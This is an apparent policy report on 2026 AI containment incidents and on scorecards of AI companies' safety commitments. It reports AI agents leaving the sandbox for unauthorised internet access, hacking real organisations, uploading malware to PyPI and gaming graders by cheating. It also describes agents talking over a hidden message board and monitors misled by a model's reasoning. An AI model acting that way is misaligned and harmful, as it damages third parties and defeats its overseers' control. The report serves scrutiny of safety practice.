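Companies test a model's hacking ability inside a sandbox, a set of computers that should have no route to the outside world. They switch off many of the safeguards that protect the public to see what the model can do without them. The model is therefore most dangerous during the test, and the company depends heavily on the sandbox to contain it.

OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could install software through an internal service called Artifactory, which was a weak point in their sandbox. On 8 May 2026, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that needed files it could not reach. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent tried and failed to get online through Artifactory, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent used the service to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents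 found the notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory.

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this at the time. One team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the agents were online again the next day.

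They then looked for answers to ExploitGym tasks on Hugging Face. Between 10 and 13 July they used passwords and keys that people had exposed online, together with previously unknown flaws, to break into the company's systems. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI's security monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement two days later.

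OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour partly to training. Agents had earned rewards for cheating, and attempts to find hidden files and probe the system became more common during one training run. The agents also rarely gave up. During the break-in, 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Most agents had already found the right flag by cheating, but continued because they believed the automatic grader would check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so attacking Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

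The announcement led Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The exercises, built by Anthropic's testing partner Irregular, were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access.

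In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation after scanning roughly 9,000 targets. It stopped when it concluded that the organisation was real.

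In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models appeared to think that everything was a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

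They also reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first review had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no others as severe.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case from its own testing. The testers had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the live internet, where it took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios reported that Meta had also acknowledged that a model hacked real systems during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini model had hacked three companies.

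The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic exposed different weaknesses in containment. OpenAI's agents broke through a working barrier, while Anthropic had assumed a barrier that was not there. A stronger sandbox would help with the first problem, but the second requires someone to check before each test that the sandbox is closed. The Anthropic incident also means that using outside testers can add a risk, because the company then depends on another organisation's computers.

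Spot checks would probably not have caught the problem at Anthropic. The three incidents in its first review involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 5,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a four in five chance of seeing none of the six.

### Why disclosure matters

In 2026 OpenAI released a technical report on the break-in, with a timeline that included its staff's missed chances. Anthropic released the full record of what Mythos 5 did. The 2023 White House commitments did not include publishing a detailed account each time a company's own safety measures failed.

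OpenAI could not easily have stayed silent, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence that practices have changed, because the first two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so it could probably have kept those incidents quiet. California's reporting duty may also have made companies more willing to disclose incidents.

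Anthropic looked for its incidents because OpenAI had published one, and it found the fourth while gathering records for an independent investigation that METR was preparing. Both companies have since set up regular ways of publishing such cases. But they still choose most of what the public sees, and their first accounts may change, as Anthropic's explanation of the cause did.

### OpenAI's controls in November 2026

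OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out how the company tries to control a model from training to release. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and use by the public. A model must pass a safety review before each move to a wider group of users, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think it can yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model can do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the physical computer, and a network boundary that cuts off the whole group of computers.

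OpenAI also sets teams of its strongest models to attack these barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that the models found ways to escape virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. This is better evidence than a description of the barriers because it comes from tests that found faults. It also suggests that a sandbox needs constant testing as models improve.

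In August OpenAI said that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had first stopped running research models anywhere they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume.

OpenAI built a central system for stopping models quickly, which connects to all the research jobs in which models produce output. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Researchers do not have to build a stop function into their own programs, and the system is designed so that output stops even if the system itself fails.

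On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training exercise exploited a badly configured address service to send questions to a chatbot outside the company. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. But OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it added two further barriers. Jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which should remove most of the delay in such cases.

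Once a model passes the next review, OpenAI's staff can use it for ordinary work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round restrictions and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. This is a notable change, because as recently as July the Future of Life Institute had urged OpenAI to evaluate such risks before broad internal use rather than afterwards.

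OpenAI tested its monitoring by replaying a small set of internal cases in which a model had misbehaved. Its new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of these, the model had connected to other running machines under its user's name and tried to enter machines belonging to other employees. The result is encouraging, but the company already knew about these cases, and new kinds of misbehaviour may be harder to catch. Outside testers also found ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring as it stood in July.

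Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes down while it works. Anthropic found a weakness in this method when it tested new monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitors missed the incident because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude, as the model had, that the internet was a simulation.

Safety cases are the least developed part of OpenAI's programme. In September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce these structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI has published early guidelines, but safety cases are still only a proposal, whereas OpenAI says it already uses offline training and the halt system.

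### Leaders and laggards

Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and other companies may not do the same. The Future of Life Institute found in June 2026 that the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai had no published safety framework. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish one. The institute also urged France's Mistral, another Seoul signatory, to publish a full framework.

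A company that hasn't published a safety plan may still take precautions. The institute credits Z.ai with some useful preparations for incidents and some protection against threats from models used inside the company. Alibaba has one safety team for its Qwen models and another for security across the company, and it discloses more about its models' tendency to misbehave than other Chinese developers do. Chinese companies also work under government rules, and the institute thinks its assessment of them largely reflects those rules. But outsiders can't check whether a company follows a plan they haven't seen.

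Publishing a safety framework does not guarantee that it affects release decisions. xAI's framework sets numerical thresholds, but the institute found no procedure linking a breach of them to the decision to release a model, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Google DeepMind does much more safety work, but the institute still could not tell which internal body could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

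Several of the companies without a full framework let anyone download their models. This makes outside research easier, but it prevents developers from using many of the newest safeguards, because they can't monitor a copy running on someone else's computer or halt it within 35 seconds. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities its agents used against Hugging Face. If that happens, better practice at the leading companies will protect the public less than it does now.

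### Have safeguards kept up with capabilities?

Capabilities have grown very quickly. The 40 challenges Anthropic used in February 2025 had known solutions. By the first half of 2026, its Mythos system had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and web browser, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mythos also wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

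Progress in safeguards is harder to measure. One useful measure would be the time between a breach and its discovery. In July, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet for 11 days before an alert exposed them. In September, detection took 15 minutes, but that case was simpler, and a company can only time the breaches it eventually finds. Regular drills, in which testers stage breaches without warning the people monitoring for them, would give a fairer figure.

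Another approach is to give successive models the same test. Anthropic did this with a simulated version of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is one of the clearest measured improvements, but Anthropic is cautious about it. The newer models did harm only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

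A lower rate of harmful actions can also coincide with more harm in total if companies use their models more. For example, 100 runs at a rate of 80 per cent would produce 80 harmful actions, while 300 runs at 30 per cent would produce 90. The total would return to its original level at about 2.7 times as many runs, even without counting the greater damage that a more capable model could do. Companies would therefore need to publish how much they use their models, as well as how often the models misbehave.

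The dates of the incidents suggest that safeguards have lagged behind the models. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission in May, and the company described its offline training environment in October. Anthropic did not discover until August that one of its models had attacked a real target in January. Both companies made substantial changes, but only after the incidents showed that their earlier protections were inadequate. Anthropic expects safety work to get harder because more advanced models are more difficult to monitor and to train not to cheat.

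## What public scorecards say about kept promises

Three recent scorecards, all based mainly on public documents, rate the same AI companies very differently. Anthropic, for example, earned 80 per cent on one, 34 per cent on another and a C+ on the third. The raters measured different things, and only the study of the White House commitments was designed mainly to test whether companies had done what they promised.

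### The White House commitments

Eight more companies signed the White House commitments in September 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024, which brought the total to sixteen. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 for each indicator.

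The team accepted evidence only from the company's own publications, such as blog posts, technical reports and policies, and stopped collecting it at the end of 2024. They gave a 1 if they found enough public evidence that the company had done what the phrase describes, and a 0 if they found too little or none.

Two team members each scored all 480 company-indicator pairs separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 per cent. The whole team then settled the rest. The level of agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about half of the final scores were 1s, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time.

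The vague wording of the commitments caused much of the disagreement. One, for example, mentions "protecting children" without saying how. Meta received the point for this commitment because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The team's rule was to give credit for a constructive step even if the company's other behaviour contradicted it.

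The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 76.7 per cent and Microsoft with 73.3 per cent. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, or four indicators. The order at the top means little, because OpenAI beat Anthropic by one indicator and the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company.

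The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the early signatories' businesses better. Six of those seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI, and they averaged 74.4 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 per cent, below the average for the later group. Inflection is just one company, but its score suggests that the gap is due more to the kind of company that signed early than to the date.

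### How the team scored model security

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues split this commitment into three indicators: storing the weights in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to only the staff who need it.

OpenAI and Microsoft each scored two out of three, or 67 per cent, because they had described a secure research environment and access controls but no insider-threat programme. Anthropic also scored 67 per cent, for a secure environment and an insider-threat programme. Amazon and Google each met one indicator and scored 33 per cent. Nearly all the other companies scored zero.

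The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 per cent in its summary and 22.9 per cent in its results. They differ only because Palantir has a zero in the text and full marks in the table of scores. Either figure would be the lowest average of the eight commitments.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92.2 per cent. However, half of them did not make models that produce sound or images, and the team gave these companies full marks because the promise did not apply. Each gained four indicators this way, as many as Apple earned in total. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

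Wang and colleagues treated weight security differently. Signatories that mostly do not develop models could score zero on this commitment, even though the team acknowledges that it makes little sense for them. A promise that did not apply to a company could therefore raise or lower its score.

Others repeat the ranking without the explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies most committed to measures such as watermarking and least committed to weight security. Readers could easily conclude that companies worked hard on the first and neglected the second, but the scoring rules account for part of the difference.

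Wang and colleagues also had no scores from before July 2023. Some companies may already have been doing these things, so the study cannot show how much the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their actions six months after making a commitment, partly to make this clearer.

### What safety frameworks commit companies to

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, studied the twelve safety frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), assesses how much these documents commit companies to, compared with good practice in industries that have managed serious risks for decades. It does not test whether companies followed the frameworks.

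The 65 criteria adapt methods from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. One is risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, which it should state as both a severity and a probability. The company should then choose measurable warning signs and decide in advance which protections it must have in place when each one appears. Another borrowed principle is that the people who assess a risk should be independent of those who decide whether to go ahead.

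OpenAI's framework falls far short of this standard. It puts numbers on how severe a harm must be, but does not state what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. A full risk tolerance might, for example, also require the chance to stay below one in a million per year. OpenAI scored 10 per cent on this criterion, and no company scored higher.

The researchers scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent and took marks off for loose wording, such as "may" instead of "will". They gave some criteria more weight than others, but the four dimensions below count equally.

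| Dimension | What a framework should contain | Median score | Score from combining the best passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown dangers and work out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A risk tolerance, with measurable thresholds for danger and for safeguards | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Specific safeguards, and checks that they keep working | 21% | 54% |
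| Risk governance | Who decides, who can challenge the decision and who audits it | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18, xAI and Nvidia each scored 16, Magic scored 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8.

G42's third place warrants some caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. They also point out that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them.

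The last column of the table shows that an imaginary company that copied the best existing passage on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where other industries offer many examples to follow. Only G42, for example, had set up a formal risk committee of managers, and seven of the twelve frameworks contained nothing on internal audit. In risk analysis, even the imaginary company would score only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods for AI.

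None of the twelve companies promised to let external evaluators report their findings without interference, so all of them scored zero on that criterion.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could compare versions. In February 2025 xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it had replaced this with a statement that it "may" give outside testers access to unredacted documents. Google DeepMind had used a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, but its next version gave no number. Neither company clearly justified the changes. Their practices may have stayed the same, but outsiders now have less to hold them to.

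Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could earn marks for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's score applies to the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than promises. The July 2026 edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (how companies plan to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

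Institute staff gathered evidence from company documents, news reports, other groups' tests of the models, and their own survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

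| Company | Score, winter 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 | F |

Letter grades can make small changes look larger than they are. OpenAI's grade dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, and one passage of the July report still lists the grade as a C+.

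Meta's rise and the falls at xAI and DeepSeek are large enough to deserve attention. Reviewers noted that Meta had carried out more safety tests, and they criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. But the Index also changed. The winter edition from the Future of Life Institute had 35 indicators and eight reviewers. Since then, the institute has added indicators on serious incidents and military use, two reviewers have left and one has joined. Meta also answered the latest survey after missing the previous one, while xAI answered the previous survey but missed the latest.

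The Index is a poor guide to whether companies keep their promises. Only a few of its indicators concern voluntary commitments, and some of those only record whether a company signed one. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the same edition in which reviewers criticised Anthropic and three other companies for weakening their pledges to pause. A single grade does not show when a framework has become more detailed but its most important promise has become weaker.

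### Why Anthropic scored both 80 and 34 per cent

Anthropic scored 80 per cent because Wang and colleagues found adequate public evidence for 24 of 30 fairly modest promises. Its score of 34 per cent measures how closely one document matches a demanding standard that no AI company comes close to meeting.

Different marking systems widen the gap between scores. A company that has taken a small but real step on every subject could score 100 per cent if raters mark only yes or no, but 25 per cent if they give partial marks for partial work.

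Both studies scored companies on how they protect model weights, so those scores can be compared directly. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic 67 per cent and Amazon 33 per cent. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 40 per cent and Amazon 74 per cent, the highest of the twelve companies. Amazon's framework spends nearly three pages on security and names the encryption standards it uses. Anthropic's framework gave security details for its less dangerous models but only general aims for the next level up.

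Amazon therefore scores half as high as Anthropic in one study and almost twice as high in the other. The studies gave credit for different details, and Wang and colleagues did not count anything published after 2024. The Future of Life Institute does not rate companies' investment in weight security, because they disclose so little about it.

### How fair are the scores?

Companies can reasonably object that these raters treat undisclosed work as work not done. Of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish what they did. A company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero on that commitment, even though it kept its promise.

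Wang and colleagues reply that the companies made these promises publicly and have endorsed transparency, so it is fair to judge them on what they disclose. The researchers accept that complete openness about security could help a thief. But at least one company had disclosed something on each of the three security indicators, so others could probably disclose more without much danger.

A company's silence is stronger evidence of a missing safeguard for some promises than for others. Suppose that 50 out of 100 companies have an insider-threat programme and 40 of those keep it secret. Of the 90 companies that say nothing, 44 per cent have a programme, so an outsider can infer almost nothing from their silence. Now suppose that 50 companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their models, and only two fail to advertise it. Of the 52 silent companies, just 4 per cent have such a scheme. Companies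 have good reason to advertise these rewards, because a reward that nobody has heard of attracts few reports. The zeros that eight companies received for third-party reporting are therefore much stronger evidence of a missing safeguard than the zeros for weight security.

A good score can also be misleading, because a company may not do what it has published. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, although the company had promised in its framework to share the results. They accept that their method overrates companies that write detailed promises and then ignore them. They think outsiders can identify these companies only through independent audits.

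The Future of Life Institute's reviewers can partly correct for this problem because they also see news reports, lawsuits and test results. They marked Meta down on governance, for example, because its treatment of dissenting employees did not match its written policy. But they still depend on problems becoming public. In the July edition they ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence gathered before the company disclosed that its agents had been reaching the internet without permission.

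The institute also lets each reviewer decide how much each indicator counts within a domain, so that experts can emphasise what they think matters most. But it keeps reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's grade.

The broad ranking probably does not depend on these choices, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received better grades than xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral in all six domains. Closer rankings are more sensitive to such choices. For example, Z.ai ranks above xAI only because of its better grade for current harms, and xAI's letter grade is equal or higher in every other domain.

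Even if the weights were fixed, scorers would still influence the totals by choosing how many indicators to give each commitment. Wang and colleagues weighted every indicator equally, but they used seven indicators for public reporting and two for third-party reporting. Public reporting therefore counts three and a half times as much toward a company's total, although the White House text does not rank one above the other.

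The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on the issues it grades. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Some indicators reflect its political aims. Companies can gain credit for supporting AI safety laws, for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be controlled, and for answering the institute's own survey.

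These three indicators probably have little effect on the result. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in that domain equally, the three would account for 5 per cent of the overall score, or about 0.2 points at most, which is less than Google DeepMind's 0.69-point lead over Meta. The reviewers' general outlook could matter more. A less worried panel might give every company a higher grade, but would be less likely to change the order. All three scorecards, including the one by university researchers Wang and colleagues, put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places. This agreement is reassuring, but the scorecards are not fully independent. All three rely heavily on company documents, and the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks.

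Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises companies that let anyone download their models, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. This is a fair criticism of some indicators, such as whether a company prevents users from training a model to drop its safeguards. But Mistral could publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul and still let people download its models.

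Companies seem to care about the grades. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey drew little interest at first but was now affecting discussions inside companies. He has an obvious stake in believing this, but the growing number of replies offers some support.

### What a regulator could conclude

Scorecards are most reliable for finding out what companies have written. They show which companies have no framework, which subjects a framework leaves out and which promises have become weaker. Regulators can check many of these findings themselves, because Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of their scores.

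Scorecards can also help a regulator judge whether a demand is reasonable. If a company says it cannot appoint a risk committee or test its models every three months, the regulator can point to a competitor that has promised to do so. The regulator should still check whether the competitor has kept that promise.

Low scores can help regulators decide what to ask. A zero for insider threats, for example, would be a good reason to request a company's security records, but not to fine it. Regulators with few staff could start with the subjects on which a company has said least, then check some high scorers, because a company with a well-written policy may still have poor practices.

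A regulator could not establish from these scores alone that a company had broken a promise, because for most indicators the raters had only the company's own account of what it did. A regulator also could not conclude that one company's models are safer than another's. A company with better paperwork may also have a more capable model, which could do more damage if its safeguards failed.

The framework study may be most useful where the law makes companies follow their own frameworks. California can fine a large developer for a violation, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. If a framework says only that a company "may consider" a pause, it would be very hard to show that the company had violated it. Companies therefore have conflicting incentives, because specific promises earn them better scores but also make them easier to fine.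 A regulator with the power to set minimum contents for frameworks could reduce this problem by requiring the same level of detail from every company.

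## What companies did when a commitment became costly

A company that promises to hold back dangerous models loses nothing until it has a valuable one to hold back. Since 2025, several companies have reached or come close to that point, and their choices are a better guide than the wording to how reliable the promises are.

### Why a company might break its word

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if the expected penalty for breaking it is greater than what it would gain by breaking it (G). The expected penalty is *p* × F, where *p* is the chance that outsiders find out and F is what the company then loses in fines and trust.

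Competition can make G positive even if every company would rather they all kept the promise. Suppose two companies have promised to pause. Each rushed release costs each company $2 billion, because an accident at one damages public trust in the other. A company that releases while its rival waits also takes $3 billion of business from it. The table shows one company's result in billions of dollars.

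| | Rival pauses | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 0 | −5 |
| Company releases | +1 | −4 |

Both companies do better if they pause together than if they release together, but each is $1 billion better off releasing, whatever its rival does. If a breach has a one in four chance of being discovered, the loss from a discovered breach, F, must be more than $4 billion to make pausing the better choice. Legal fines are far too small, so F has to come mostly from customers who leave, employees who resign and politicians who stop believing the company.

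A company can also choose a less damaging way out of its promise than breaking it secretly. A secret breach may go unnoticed, but it does great damage if it comes out. If the company openly rewrites the rule first, everybody knows, but it can explain its reasons and technically breaks nothing. If it instead reads the rule very narrowly, outsiders may suspect a breach without being able to prove one.

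### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model needed stronger safeguards than it had, Anthropic would first try temporary measures, such as blocking some answers. If these were not enough, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training any equally capable model until the required security was in place.

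A footnote allowed an exception if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The original 2023 policy had allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI.

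Anthropic followed the policy the first time that doing so was difficult. In May 2025 the company could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping amateurs produce chemical or biological weapons, so it activated stronger safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, describes this work in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Many departments had to cooperate, and some customers complained when filters blocked harmless requests. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to this kind of misuse without something very like the policy.

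The next level would have been far more burdensome. People at Anthropic understood the policy to require protection against theft by governments once models passed the next thresholds, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would pass them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar.

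On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections, but it now only recommends stronger security against governments.

Anthropic would still delay a model in two situations, both involving AI that could compress two years of earlier AI progress into one. If Anthropic had such a model and a clear lead, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it lost the lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had contained the risk, it would wait until it matched them.

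Anthropic's main reason is that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism. Anthropic (2026) also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling when a model has crossed a threshold.

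Karnofsky particularly stresses this last problem. Nine months after Anthropic activated the stronger safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite putting considerable effort into a controlled trial. A company that paused on such uncertain evidence might persuade nobody else to stop. Karnofsky also rejects the kind of two-company model set out above. He argues that an understanding between the leaders would not be enough, because some companies close behind them would use a pause to try to overtake them.

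Critics accept that competition is a problem but say Anthropic led people to expect more. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another says people made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replies that he always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

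Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They still regret the loss of a powerful signal, because stopping work shows that a company takes a danger seriously and will attract much more attention than a report that admits the danger and then justifies a release.

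Anthropic changed its rule because it expected to have to choose between pausing and falling behind. By its own account, no competitor had yet forced that choice, so it did not break its promise. Hermle and Leicht's prediction that companies would discard inconvenient policies therefore seems right about the most demanding part of Anthropic's policy, but not about the safeguards Anthropic adopted in May 2025 and has promised to maintain.

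Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, so anyone who wants to hold the company to it first needs to know which version applied.

### OpenAI's disputed clause

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises that before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at that level, it will have safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developers' intentions.

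OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-5.3-Codex. The model's system card describes a monitoring system that covered this use but examined the model's actions only after they happened. OpenAI acknowledged that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

OpenAI argued that the framework did not require such safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. It said the wording was "ambiguous" and was meant to require them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had enough of this ability to cause the harm in question.

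The framework gives this reading some support. Its explanation of the danger describes a model that has High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy and could get round the company's sandboxes or monitoring. But the list of required safeguards, in the next column of the same table, contains no such condition, so the plain wording supports the critics.

The April 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interpreted the clause before there was anything to dispute, saying that High cyber ability alone would "probably" trigger the safeguards. The text may therefore have been a little unclear even to an outside reader with no stake in the answer. According to Gallagher, Steven Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz later concluded that it was not ambiguous. Gallagher also points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release.

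OpenAI's reading also depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but the company admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that the model completed none of its multi-stage attack scenarios and often lost track of what it was doing between stages. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.

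Given the mixed evidence, OpenAI could have applied the safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it could not show that a risk was low. Instead, OpenAI went ahead with the release without them. Three months later, agents in its training runs began to find ways out of their sandbox, the kind of behaviour the clause was meant to guard against.

### Google's update and xAI's limit

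The main source for the next two cases is Gallagher, who favours stricter rules but also reports the companies' replies.

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode that gives its Gemini 3 model longer to reason. Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

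When Gallagher asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had also run further evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

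If so, the first answer was wrong and the public had used a new model for a week without a report on it. But in the clause Gallagher quotes, Google promises to run evaluations, not to publish them. If Google ran the extra tests before the launch, it may have kept that promise, even if its account was confusing. The extra reasoning time may also explain some of the difference in scores. Dated test records would largely settle the question, but they are not public.

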